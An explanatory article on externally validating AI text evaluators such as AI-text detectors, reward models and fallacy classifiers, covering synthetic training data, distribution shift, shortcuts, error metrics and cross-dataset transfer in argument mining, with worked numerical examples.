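# Testing AI text evaluators on human writing, other models' outputs and adversarial paraphrases

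## What does it mean to validate a text-evaluation model externally?

A text-evaluation model is a program that gives a text a label or a score. Schools use such models to flag essays that a chatbot may have written, online platforms use them to filter abuse, and AI companies use them to grade chatbots' answers during training. Many are language models, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers have adapted to judge text. Validating a text-evaluation model means measuring how often its labels or scores are right. External validation does this with texts from a source that wasn't used to build the model. The distinction matters because developers often build and first test these models on text that they had one or a few language models generate for that purpose.

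The simplest kind of text evaluator is the detector, which answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a summary contains an invented fact. It usually computes a score from the text and compares it with a threshold, as does the detector described in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026). A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns the score itself. Developers train it to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then train chatbots to score well on it. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, warn that a spurious cue in the reward model can push a chatbot towards answers that score better but are worse. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted or fine-tuned to grade other texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual formats: a mark for a single response, a choice between two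 responses, or a grade against a reference answer.

### Authorship and content

For testing, the type of model matters less than what it evaluates. An AI-text detector predicts whether a language model wrote a text. A content evaluator assesses a property of the content, such as a fallacy, a factual error, a threat or overall quality, regardless of who wrote it.

The two react differently to a new generator, meaning a new language model whose texts come up for evaluation. Language models differ in style. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to the same prompts from eight models of eight families, among them GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-4 Maverick, and trained a simple classifier to identify the source. It was right 81% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. After they had paraphrased every answer in full, cropped its beginning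 and end, and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 56%. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. For pairs within the Llama family, the same classifier scored between 61% and 72%, against 50% for guessing. So a new generator, especially one from a new family, adds texts with their own traces to the class that an AI-text detector has to recognise. An older detector may still recognise them, since all language models may share some traits, but this has to be checked.

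The right answer for a content evaluator doesn't depend on who or what wrote the text. A circular argument is circular whether a student, Claude or Llama wrote it. But a change of generator can still cause the evaluator to make mistakes. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) provides a small example that, unusually, goes from human text to machine text. The researchers fine-tuned a classifier of narrative space on human fiction, applied it to stories by several language models, and compared its labels with 600 that human annotators had agreed on. Performance stayed within a narrow range for every model except Mistral 3.2, which sometimes produced text that was not well-formed prose. The annotators marked those cases as containing no space, but the classifier, which had seen nothing like them in training, tended to assign a spatial label anyway.

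### How a synthetic dataset comes about

Labelled human text is scarce and expensive, but generated text can replace it to some extent. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026), the language model Llama-3 70B wrote training texts in 11 languages for tasks such as sorting sentences by topic. Much smaller models trained on as few as 50 of these texts classified better than Llama-3 70B itself, on average across tasks.

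Their method is typical. They put 10 randomly chosen human examples into a prompt and asked for new texts with a given label. They then prompted the same generator to judge whether each new text was acceptable, and checked a subset by hand. They repeated this until they had 200 texts per label.

Datasets of bad arguments are made in much the same way. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (2024), ChatGPT is given a topic, a side to take, the definition of one of thirteen fallacy types and some examples, and is told to write an argument of at most 25 words. One of the resulting arguments is that all cannabis smokers are successful because one of them is. For *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.2 to insert a named fallacy, such as affirming the consequent, into an argument that a model had already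 written. *MisSynth* (2025) uses generated fallacies to fine-tune models that classify misuse of scientific claims about health, because there are few annotated real cases.

In all these datasets, the label initially records what someone asked the generator to produce, which may differ from what it produced. Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, published over 5,000 pairs of logical and fallacious arguments from debates between language models and had a second model confirm the fallacy labels. But they noted that the model arguing the case lacked a thorough grasp of logical fallacies, and the model checking the labels may not have had a better one.

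Authorship labels are safer, since whoever runs the generator knows what it wrote. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) took 12,000 human texts and had seven language models write a counterpart to each under six prompting styles, which gave 504,000 AI texts. They split the source texts 50:17:33 for training, tuning and testing. Authorship labels can still be disputed when a language model has only polished a human text, which *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* counts as LLM-generated.

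In an invented example, a team wants a detector of fallacious arguments for a school debating site. It asks one generator, Generator A, for 2,000 short essays on 500 public questions. For each question, two essays are to be sound and two are to commit a named fallacy. The team labels each essay according to its prompt, shuffles the essays, trains the detector on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. The detector classifies 388 of those 400 correctly, or 97%. The team then collects 200 essays by students, and two teachers agree that 50 are fallacious and 150 are sound. The detector classifies 160 of these correctly, or 80%.

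### Counting the errors

The student essays break down like this:

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious essays | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound essays | 30 | 120 | 150 |

An essay is "positive" if it has the property the detector is meant to find, in this case a fallacy. The false-positive rate is the share of sound essays that the detector wrongly flags, which is 30 of 150, or 20%. The false-negative rate is the share of fallacious essays that it misses, which is 10 of 50, also 20%, though this figure is rough because it is based on so few essays.

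A teacher with a pile of flagged essays has a different worry. Of the 70 flagged essays only 40 are fallacious, so the detector's precision is 57%. Its recall, the share of fallacious essays that it catches, is 80%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is 0.67 for the fallacious class and 0.86 for the sound class, and macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. Macro F1 is preferable to accuracy here because the classes are imbalanced. A detector that labelled every essay sound would be 75% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.43.

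Macro F1, unlike the two error rates, depends on the mix of fallacious and sound essays. If the pile had held 100 of each, the same error rates would have given a macro F1 of 0.80. Synthetic test sets are often balanced and real collections seldom are, so when macro F1 drops from one to the other, part of the drop can come from the change in mix alone.

All the counts in the table depend on the threshold. With a higher threshold, the detector flags fewer sound essays but misses more fallacious ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold, but calculating it requires the detector's scores as well as its verdicts. Pairing every fallacious essay with every sound one gives 50 × 150 = 7,500 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the fallacious essay has the higher score. If there are 6,600 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.88.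 A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it can hide a serious failure. Suppose the detector gave every student essay a score 0.2 higher than it would give a comparable essay by Generator A. The ranking among student essays, and so the AUROC, would not change, but many more sound essays would cross the old threshold. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar failure in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. Its AUROC in Great Britain and Ireland showed no systematic decline over 2001–2011, but by the end of that period its average predicted risk was 7.6%, while 2.8% of patients died.

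### Why a random split is not enough

The debating-site team could not have predicted the 80% from the 97%, because Generator A wrote the essays on both sides of the split from the same prompts.

In medical statistics, internal validation means evaluating a model on the data used to develop it, or on other data from the same source (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*). Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", because both come from one dataset even though no patient appears in both. They also point out that a disappointed researcher can keep splitting the data until the result looks better.

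Internal validation catches overfitting, where a model has fitted quirks of its particular training texts and does worse on new texts from the same source. It doesn't catch reliance on quirks of the source itself, because these appear in both the training and held-out texts. For example, if Generator A often opens its fallacious essays with "Everyone knows that", a detector can score well on the held-out essays by using that phrase alone. A surface cue like this, which predicts the label in the training source but not in general, is called a shortcut.

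Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep learning model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a randomly split test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex and similar patient details, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely above chance. Much of the model's original performance apparently came from differences in who the patients were and how the hospital had handled them, rather than from signs of fracture in the images.

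A careless split between training and test data can fail even as internal validation. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) built an AI-text detector for summaries of Japanese research grants, using two AI versions of each human abstract. An ordinary random split could have put a human abstract in the training data and its AI version in the test data, so the study kept all versions of each abstract together. The debating-site team should likewise have kept the four essays on each question together. That would prevent the leakage, but every essay would still come from Generator A.

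Many published scores are internal in this way. For *CoCoLoFa*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 people to write news comments containing specific fallacies, with a language model available to help. They report an F1 of 0.86 for detecting fallacies in the held-out comments. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.950 and a false-positive rate of 0.062 on held-out British paragraphs, so about one in sixteen human paragraphs was wrongly flagged as LLM-generated. These numbers are fine as long as nobody reads them as forecasts of performance on other people's text.

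### Three external tests

External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on data from another source. Van Calster and colleagues describe internal validation as assessing reproducibility and external validation as assessing transportability. Performance commonly drops in external validation. They cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external data. About a third of that drop arose because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Similarly, student essays may contain subtler fallacies than Generator A's, in which case even a sound detector would do worse on them.

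They also argue that no model can ever be called "externally valid", because one external test covers only one place and time. Anyone testing a text-evaluation model therefore has to choose which other sources to try, and three of them expose different faults.

For an AI-text detector, every human-written text is a negative example, so testing on human writing measures only the false-positive rate, or how often the detector flags human writing as AI-generated. No other test can measure this. For a content evaluator, human writing can reveal both false positives and false negatives. It also tests whether the labels fit the errors people make. Generator A wrote its fallacies from definitions, whereas students leave out premises, change the subject and contradict themselves. A detector that has learned only textbook examples may miss these errors, and essays from other generators would not reveal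 the problem if they were also written from definitions.

**Other generators' outputs.** The team gives the same prompts to Generators B and C and changes nothing else. If accuracy falls, the evaluator probably depends on Generator A's style, provided that B and C followed their instructions as well as A did. The student essays could not isolate this cause because they differ from A's outputs in spelling, length and kind of mistake all at once. For an AI-text detector, this test measures the false-negative rate, which is the share of the new generators' text that the detector misses. B and C should come from model families other than A's, because *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that each family generally has its own writing style.

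Xia and colleagues show the value of changing one thing at a time by varying the prompt, the generator and the subject area separately. Their detectors were near-perfect on text like their training data, but those trained on scientific abstracts fell as low as 57% on news articles, with the generator held constant. If they had changed the generator as well, it might have seemed to be the cause of the drop.

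Testing on reworded text compares an evaluator's verdict on a text with its verdict on a rewording that deserves the same one. The topic, argument and true label stay fixed, so if the verdict flips, the change in wording caused it, and the tester knows that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong without having to know which. Wu and colleagues show a leading reward model reversing its preference between two answers after a change of a few words. Agreement between the two verdicts proves much less, since a detector that flagged every essay under 150 words would give the same verdict on most rewordings and still be useless on student work.

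A paraphrase test depends on label preservation, the condition that the reworded text still deserves the original's label. This is hard to ensure. Wu and colleagues note that putting an answer in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, which could justify a lower score. They therefore make the same change to both answers in a pair and check only whether the ranking stays the same. The problem is worse for authorship labels. If a language model paraphrases a student's sound essay, the essay is still sound, but the student no longer wrote all of its words, so a changed result from an AI-text detector may be correct.

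## Why can a model do well on synthetic text and badly elsewhere?

The debating-site detector correctly classified 97% of Generator A's held-out essays and 80% of the students' essays. The drop could have several causes. The students may write in ways that were absent from the detector's training data, the teachers may mean something else by "fallacious", or the detector may have learned a quirk of Generator A's writing rather than anything about arguments. These causes need different fixes, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

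### Shifts in the texts, the labels and the mix

A detector in effect estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability that the label $y$ is correct for a text $x$. Developers fit this estimate to one collection of labeled texts. Distribution shift is the statistical term for any difference between that collection and the texts the detector later processes, including differences in how they are labeled.

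Sometimes only the texts change, and the right label for any given text stays the same. Students misspell words, go off topic and write sentences that Generator A never would. The detector's estimate may be good for essays like Generator A's but little better than a guess for others, because training never corrected its errors on them. Every change of source brings some shift of this kind, so finding one does little to show that it caused the errors, which is hard to establish.

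The meaning of the label can also change. An essay is labeled "fallacious" in the synthetic set if the team asked for a fallacy, but in the student set if two teachers found one. Suppose Generator A wrote a sound argument in 10% of the cases where the team asked for a fallacious one. A flawless judge would call those essays sound and score only 95% on a balanced synthetic test, while a detector that had just learned to guess which kind of essay the prompt requested could score 100%.

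There is experimental evidence that training on synthetic text with unfaithful labels makes classifiers worse on human writing. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) used language models to write 10,000 course reviews. Each prompt specified one to three aspects of a course, such as workload or exam fairness, and a sentiment towards each. A language model then scored how well each review supported these labels. Classifiers trained on the lowest-scoring reviews performed far worse on two collections of real student feedback. Filtering out poorly supported reviews reduced sentiment errors on one of the two collections. The task and the method of generation stayed the same throughout, so unfaithful labels are the most likely cause, although the low-scoring reviews may also differ in other ways, such as by covering vaguer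 aspects.

The effect of a change in how common each class is can be calculated without an experiment. The debating-site detector had a precision of 57% on the student essays, a quarter of which were fallacious. If only one essay in twenty is fallacious and the error rates stay at 20%, then 1,000 essays contain 50 fallacious ones, of which the detector flags 40, and 950 sound ones, of which it flags 190. Precision falls to 17%, even though the detector works as well as before on each class. The team can adjust for this if it knows the new mix and the essays within each class haven't changed.

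But balanced synthetic classes can help in training. In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) started with a small human-labelled set for each of ten social-science classification tasks, then added either more human-labelled texts or texts generated by GPT-4 or Llama-2. On balanced two-class tasks, the generated texts were little or no better than the human ones. They did better when the task was to sort texts into 13 emotions or nine social dimensions, some of them rare. The researchers had boosted the rare classes before generating texts, while the human additions came from the original unbalanced data. As Møller and colleagues suggest, the balance probably explains the advantage, so the result is weak evidence that the generated texts were better examples.

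### Shortcuts

Suppose the phrase "Everyone knows that" appears in 90% of Generator A's fallacious essays and in 10% of its sound ones. A detector that flags an essay whenever it contains this phrase, and ignores everything else, catches 90% of the fallacious essays and passes 90% of the sound ones. With balanced classes its accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{cue} \mid \text{fallacious}) + 1 - P(\text{cue} \mid \text{sound})\right]$$

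For Generator A's essays this gives ½ × (0.9 + 1 − 0.1), or 90%. If students use the phrase in 30% of fallacious essays and 30% of the rest, it gives ½ × (0.3 + 1 − 0.3), or 50%, which is no better than chance. The score depends only on the difference between the two rates, so it would also be 50% if students used the phrase in 5% of both kinds of essay, or in 80%.

An unbalanced test set can hide this. Of the 200 student essays, 150 are sound and 50 are fallacious. The phrase detector would flag 45 of the sound essays and 15 of the fallacious ones. Its accuracy would be 60%, which looks like modest skill but is lower than the 75% it would get by flagging nothing.

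Training tends to favour such a cue. A second detector that follows the argument might be right 80% of the time on anyone's essays, while the phrase detector is right 90% of the time on Generator A's essays but only 50% of the time on balanced student essays. Training that minimises errors on Generator A's essays will therefore move towards the phrase, and a team that compares the two detectors on held-out essays from Generator A will also choose the phrase detector. Real detectors combine many cues, some of which hold up elsewhere, so their accuracy usually drops less than this.

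A shortcut could explain a fall from 90% to 50%, but so could a change in what the label means. Demonstrating a shortcut requires controlling the cue. In the hip-fracture study, researchers did this by matching cases on scanner and patient details. The debating-site team could insert "Everyone knows that" into 100 sound student essays and count how many verdicts change. It could also delete the words that make the argument and see whether the detector still does well. Reward models may also rely on shortcuts, since the format of an answer may predict which answer people preferred.

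### How the prompt gets into the style

The prompt may be why Generator A uses the phrase so often. When the team asks for a hasty generalisation, the prompt contains the word "fallacy" and a definition, which may make the whole essay shorter, more emphatic and less qualified. If so, the label has leaked from the prompt into the style, since none of these traits makes an argument fallacious. A student who generalises hastily usually doesn't realise it, and writes that essay in the same style as any other.

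The leaks can be much cruder in training data for AI-text detectors. Before training theirs, Xia and colleagues had to remove openings such as "Certainly!", unfilled placeholders for names and e-mail addresses, notes about the character count, stray asterisks and hash symbols, and the reasoning that one model printed before its answer. They also told each generator how long the human original was, but the outputs didn't always match that length. In one of their examples, the human review of a television antenna has 859 characters and Llama's basic version has fewer than 300. A detector trained on many such pairs could often tell human from generated text by length alone.

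One precaution is to choose the label and the style separately. Aperstein and Apartsin first sampled the aspects and sentiments for each review, then independently sampled the course, the student's background and the writing style. Complaints about grading were therefore paired with many styles, so the prompts didn't link label to style. The generator can still create such a link, for example by wording every complaint about grading in much the same way.

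To check that their reviews contained something to learn, they also shuffled the labels at random. Their classifier's micro-F1, which is F1 calculated from the pooled counts of all labels, fell from 0.276 to 0.182, the level of a trivial baseline. The classifier had therefore learned more than how common each label was. The test doesn't rule out leakage, though, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to leaked style as well as their link to content.

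### One model as writer and checker

Many teams ask the generator to check its own work, as Pecher and colleagues did. Suppose Generator A treats every appeal to an expert as a fallacy, including reasonable ones. When the team asks for fallacious essays, it writes some that contain only reasonable appeals, and it approves them when asked to check. The held-out essays then contain the same mistake, so a detector that learns it scores higher. The team can see the error only when someone other than the generator labels the essays.

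The logic is sound, but it is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Pecher and colleagues didn't compare self-checked training sets with independently checked ones. Aperstein and Apartsin compared their automatic checks with human labels and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, or 0.62 with a judge from a fully independent model family. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so even the independent judge disagreed with the human labels in many cases. Its scores were still useful for sorting labels, since human annotators confirmed a larger share of them as the automatic score rose.

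### Tracing the drop to features of the language

Xia and colleagues systematically studied why AI-text detectors fail on new sources. They used four kinds of text, namely scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Some prompts gave only a bare instruction, while others included three human examples or had the generator criticise and revise its own draft in a loop. For each of the 168 combinations of generator, prompting style and kind of text, the researchers trained two detectors, one based on RoBERTa and one on DeBERTa, which are small language models that developers often adapt for classification.

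To explain how accuracy changed when they varied one of the three at a time, they measured 80 features of the language, such as the share of verbs in the past tense or the frequency of "it". For each feature $f$, they calculated how far the contrast between human and AI text changed from training to test:

$$\Delta_f = \left(f^{\text{train}}_{\text{human}} - f^{\text{train}}_{\text{AI}}\right) - \left(f^{\text{test}}_{\text{human}} - f^{\text{test}}_{\text{AI}}\right)$$

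If people use the past tense more than the generator does in the training texts, but not in the test texts, $\Delta_f$ for the past tense is large, and a detector that relies on tense is likely to do badly on the test texts. The last step was to correlate $\Delta_f$ with accuracy across all the pairings of training and test data.

| What changed | Hardest case | Strongest overall correlation with a feature |
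|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Three human examples: accuracy of 80–89% | 0.116 (present tense) |
| Generator | Trained on Qwen or Solar, tested on Llama | 0.416 (past tense) |
| Kind of text | Trained on abstracts, tested on news: as low as 57% | 0.296 (passive voice) |

A correlation of 0.416 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy, so even the best single feature leaves most of it unexplained. The strongest feature also depends on the detector. The 0.416 correlation is for DeBERTa, while for RoBERTa the strongest feature with a new generator was the frequency of "it", at 0.385. The two models evidently learned different things from the same texts.

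Accuracy drops most when the kind of text changes, and these drops are the least well explained. Xia and colleagues tested 80 features for correlation with accuracy, enough that some would correlate by chance. After they corrected for this, at least 15 features remained significant for changes of generator, but none did for changes in the kind of text. They suspect that a broad shift in the language, rather than a dominant cue, causes the drops between kinds of text.

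The correlations were far higher in some settings. For reviews written by Llama, the number of short sentences correlated above 0.7 with transfer between prompts. But such figures are inflated because they come from picking the best of 80 features for each setting. The method can also miss real effects. Because $\Delta_f$ is signed, a feature that does equal harm when it shifts up or down would show almost no correlation.

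Distribution shift does not explain all of the difficulty with three-example prompts, because Llama's imitations seem to have been hard to recognise even for a detector trained on them. A DeBERTa detector trained on news articles that Llama generated from three human examples was right only 79% of the time on articles of the same kind. The equivalent figure for each of the other six generators was above 96%.

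Xia and colleagues state that the correlations they found do not establish causes. Testing for a cause would require an intervention, such as rewriting the test articles in another tense and rerunning the detectors.

### Low diversity and the cost of synthetic training data

A synthetic dataset can be too narrow even if its labels are correct and it has no obvious shortcuts. If Generator A is prompted for 2,000 essays, it may repeat a few dozen arguments in slightly different words. A detector trained on those essays then has no examples of the other arguments that students make.

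To see what synthetic training data costs overall, researchers train the same kind of classifier on human and on generated texts, then test both on human texts. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, did this for ten tasks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a leading model. It wrote 3,000 texts per label, either from instructions alone or with a few real examples in the prompt. Crowd workers compared the tasks in pairs to rank them by subjectivity. These are some of the macro F1 scores for classifiers based on BERT, another small language model, with the more subjective tasks lower down:

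| Task | Trained on human text | Generated from instructions | Generated with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam messages | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Classifiers trained on synthetic data scored a few points lower than those trained on human text on the more objective tasks, and around 40 points lower on sarcasm and humour. Adding real examples to the generation prompt usually narrowed the gap, and on irony the resulting classifier outperformed the one trained on human text. Within most tasks, classifiers trained on synthetic data also did better on less subjective texts, meaning those whose labels people agreed about. This trend was usually weaker for classifiers trained on human data.

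Li and colleagues suggest that low diversity is part of the reason. They measured how far apart the texts in each set were and found that human texts were generally the most varied, followed by texts generated with examples, then texts generated from instructions alone. By one of their two measures, the gap in diversity between human and generated texts was significantly larger on the subjective tasks. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because they didn't vary diversity while holding everything else constant.

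The comparison is also uneven, because the classifier trained on human text was usually tested on more text from the same dataset, while the classifier trained on generated text was tested on text from a different source. This may explain some of the gap. The sarcasm result looks especially doubtful. Crowd workers who labelled a sample of the headlines agreed barely more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.01), yet the classifier trained on human headlines scored 89.9. The headlines came from selected publications, and the classifier may have learned their house styles. If so, part of the 39-point gap comes from a shortcut that was not available in the text GPT-3.5-Turbo generated.

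The gap persists with newer generators. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, used open models from the Llama-3.1, Olmo-3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. On five-grade sentiment classification, a classifier trained on human text was right 58.1% of the time, and those trained on synthetic text between 38.3% and 43.0%, depending on the generator. On Yelp reviews, which were new to all the classifiers, the one trained on human text scored 57.1% and the others between 37.6% and 44.1%, so familiarity with the source of the test data can't explain this gap. Subjectivity can't fully explain the difference either, because it also appeared when the task was to mark each word as a noun, verb and so on, which leaves little to opinion. Accuracy on that task was 93.0% with human training data and between 71.9% and 82.2% with synthetic data. The generators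 in this comparison had 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and larger ones might do better.

Lago and colleagues also found many near-duplicates among the generated texts. They removed these before training, and for some tasks often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed. Near-verbatim repetition therefore can't explain the remaining gap, though subtler similarity might. They also tracked how quickly a classifier learned each text. Synthetic texts for sentiment and emotion were mostly easier to learn than human ones. Training on only the easiest third of the synthetic texts generally produced a weak classifier, while training on the easiest third of the human texts still produced a strong one. One would expect this if many synthetic texts contain an obvious cue to their label, but the experiment doesn't identify any cues.

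The amount of training data also matters. Pecher and colleagues saw no clear difference between human and synthetic training data up to about 100 texts. After that, adding human texts kept helping, but adding synthetic texts soon stopped helping. With the full training sets, models trained on human data scored up to 5 points higher in English and German and up to 10 points higher in languages with fewer resources. They also blame low diversity without testing that explanation, though a generator that keeps repeating itself would produce this pattern. On English sarcasm, their gap was at most 4 points, compared with 39 in 2023. This doesn't show that generators improved, because the sarcasm dataset was different, the training sets were much smaller, and the prompts contained ten human examples.

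Even narrow synthetic data can be useful alongside real data. In Aperstein and Apartsin's tests on two collections, classifiers trained only on synthetic course reviews reached 52% and 60% of the performance of those trained on real feedback. Classifiers trained first on the synthetic reviews and then on real feedback did as well as those trained on real feedback alone, or slightly better.

Claims that there is no gap between synthetic and natural text need careful checking. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tests how language models answer questions from contradictory documents, using 27 naturally occurring contradictions and 282 synthetic ones. It reports statistical equivalence between the two sets on two measures, with differences of 0.038 and 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the margin for equivalence was ±0.2, so a true gap of 0.15 would have counted as equivalent, and 27 natural cases is a very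 small sample. On a third measure, how faithful the answers were to the documents, scores were 0.143 lower on the synthetic cases.

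## Do models that recognise arguments in one collection recognise them in another?

A model trained on one collection of arguments often does badly on another, even when people wrote both. Most of the evidence comes from argument mining, the field that builds programs to find arguments in text and identify their parts. Its basic task is to distinguish sentences that contain an argument, such as "We should close the car park because it floods", from sentences that don't, such as "The car park has 80 spaces".

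### Seventeen collections of human text

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested whether models trained to recognise arguments in one dataset can recognise them in others. They reviewed 52 datasets from 2008 to 2024 and kept 17 English ones that were large enough, reproducible, and divided into sentences with and without an argument. The sentences come from sources including presidential debates, company earnings calls, medical abstracts, Wikipedia and tweets. They drew 850 sentences with an argument and 850 without from each dataset, and used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

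They used four small language models. Three were the standard BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT). The fourth was WRAP, which two of the researchers had earlier given extra training to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They trained each model separately on each dataset and tested it on all 17, which gives a 17 by 17 matrix of scores per model. The 17 diagonal cells show scores on held-out sentences from the training dataset, and the other 272 show how well the model transfers to a dataset it hadn't trained on.

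The best of the four models averaged a macro F1 of 0.79 when trained and tested on the same collection. When models were trained on one collection and tested on another, 97% of the scores fell below that average, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because half of the sentences in each test contain an argument.

If anything, these figures overstate how well the models transfer. They use the best of four models for each pair of datasets, so any single model would do worse on average. The researchers also tuned the training settings on labelled sentences from the target dataset, which people usually don't have when they apply a model to new text.

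Some transfers did work. BERT trained on scientific papers about sustainable development scored 0.82 on medical abstracts, a similar kind of text. More surprisingly, a model trained on online debates about vaccination scored 0.79 on Wikipedia, where the best score for a model trained on Wikipedia itself was 0.85.

The average home score is a crude standard, though, because some datasets are harder than others. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the best home score was only 0.65. A transfer that scored 0.62 there would count among the 62% of poor results, despite being just 0.03 below that best score.

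### Deleting half of each sentence

To find out what the models relied on, Feger and colleagues repeated their experiments on sentences without function words (such as "the" and "should"), discourse markers (such as "because" and "therefore") or punctuation. This removed about half of each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The remaining words mostly convey the topic, and a reader can no longer tell that the writer was recommending anything.

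The table gives results for eight of the datasets. Each figure is the macro F1 of the best of the four models.

| Dataset | Home test | Home test, words deleted | Trained on the other 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts (ABSTRCT) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Several kinds of source (UKP) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Earnings calls (FINARG) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Student essays (PE) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
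| Presidential debates (USELEC) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Tweets (TACO) | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Computer graphics papers (ARGUMINSCI) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Online debates (AEC) | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Excluding AEC, the best home score fell by only 0.05 on average, so models can get most of a good home score without the words that connect a claim to its reasons. They can probably do this because sentences with and without arguments differ in topic. Feger and colleagues found that the two groups were nearly identical in overall structure but shared less than half of their content words. The low word overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two samples of text differ in many of their rarer words.

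Average scores over the full matrix changed even less. RoBERTa stayed at 0.57, DistilBERT went from 0.56 to 0.55 and BERT from 0.58 to 0.56. Only WRAP fell much, from 0.61 to 0.56. Feger and colleagues conclude that the three standard models had not learned how arguments are built. But guessing gives 0.5, so a score of 0.57 had little room to fall, and the home tests are better evidence.

The experiment shows that topic words are enough for a good home score, but it doesn't show that the models ignored everything else in complete sentences. A model might use "because" when it is there and rely on topic words when it isn't. Some content words are also more than shortcuts, since words like "harmful" may signal an argument in any collection. However, if the models had mainly learned such general signals, they should have transferred better.

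AEC has the clearest shortcut. Its sentences come from the debating website CreateDebate, and its labels depend on five markers: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". A model only has to find these markers to do well when tested on AEC itself, where the best model scored 0.96, the highest score on any dataset. Deleting function words and discourse markers removed this cue, and the four models' scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.59. Models trained on AEC scored at most 0.63 on other datasets, and sometimes below 0.5.

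In AEC the shortcut was a set of connecting words, while in the medical abstracts it was probably the topic. AEC had the largest drop after deletion, even though its models had only learned to spot a few words. A large drop therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model followed the structure of the argument, so the deletion test has to be read together with the transfer scores.

### Training on sixteen datasets at once

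Feger and colleagues also trained each model on 16 datasets together and tested it on the remaining one. Average macro F1 was 0.66 for WRAP, 0.65 for RoBERTa, 0.64 for BERT and 0.63 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 when they trained on one dataset at a time. The best model came within 0.1 of the home score on 11 of the 17 datasets. The gap was 0.02 for earnings calls, 0.25 for computer graphics papers and 0.39 for AEC.

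The improvement may be partly due to more training data as well as more variety. A model trained on one dataset saw 1,020 sentences, and a model trained on 16 saw 16,320. A fairer test of variety would have used about 64 sentences from each of the 16 datasets to keep the total the same.

Joint training also seems to have made three of the models slightly less dependent on topic words. Deleting the connecting words lowered WRAP's score by 0.04, RoBERTa's and BERT's by 0.03 each, and DistilBERT's by 0.01. These drops were small, and all four models still scored 0.61 or 0.62 on the stripped sentences.

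WRAP's extra training helped most when the model had just one dataset to learn from. With joint training, it still came first or tied for first on 11 of the 17 datasets, but its lead was small and depended partly on TACO, a dataset of tweets. WRAP scored 0.76 on TACO, while the other models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The same two researchers created WRAP and TACO, and they originally designed WRAP for Twitter. Without TACO, WRAP's average lead over RoBERTa shrinks from 0.013 to 0.007.

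### Do the datasets agree on what an argument is?

Models do worse on other datasets partly because the datasets label arguments differently. Eleven of the 17 datasets label claims, but some define a claim as a conclusion and others as a stance on an issue. ACQUA treats sentences that compare two things, such as two programming languages, as arguments. WEBIS takes its labels from the layout of a debating website, so points for and against count as arguments and the introduction doesn't, even when it contains an argument.

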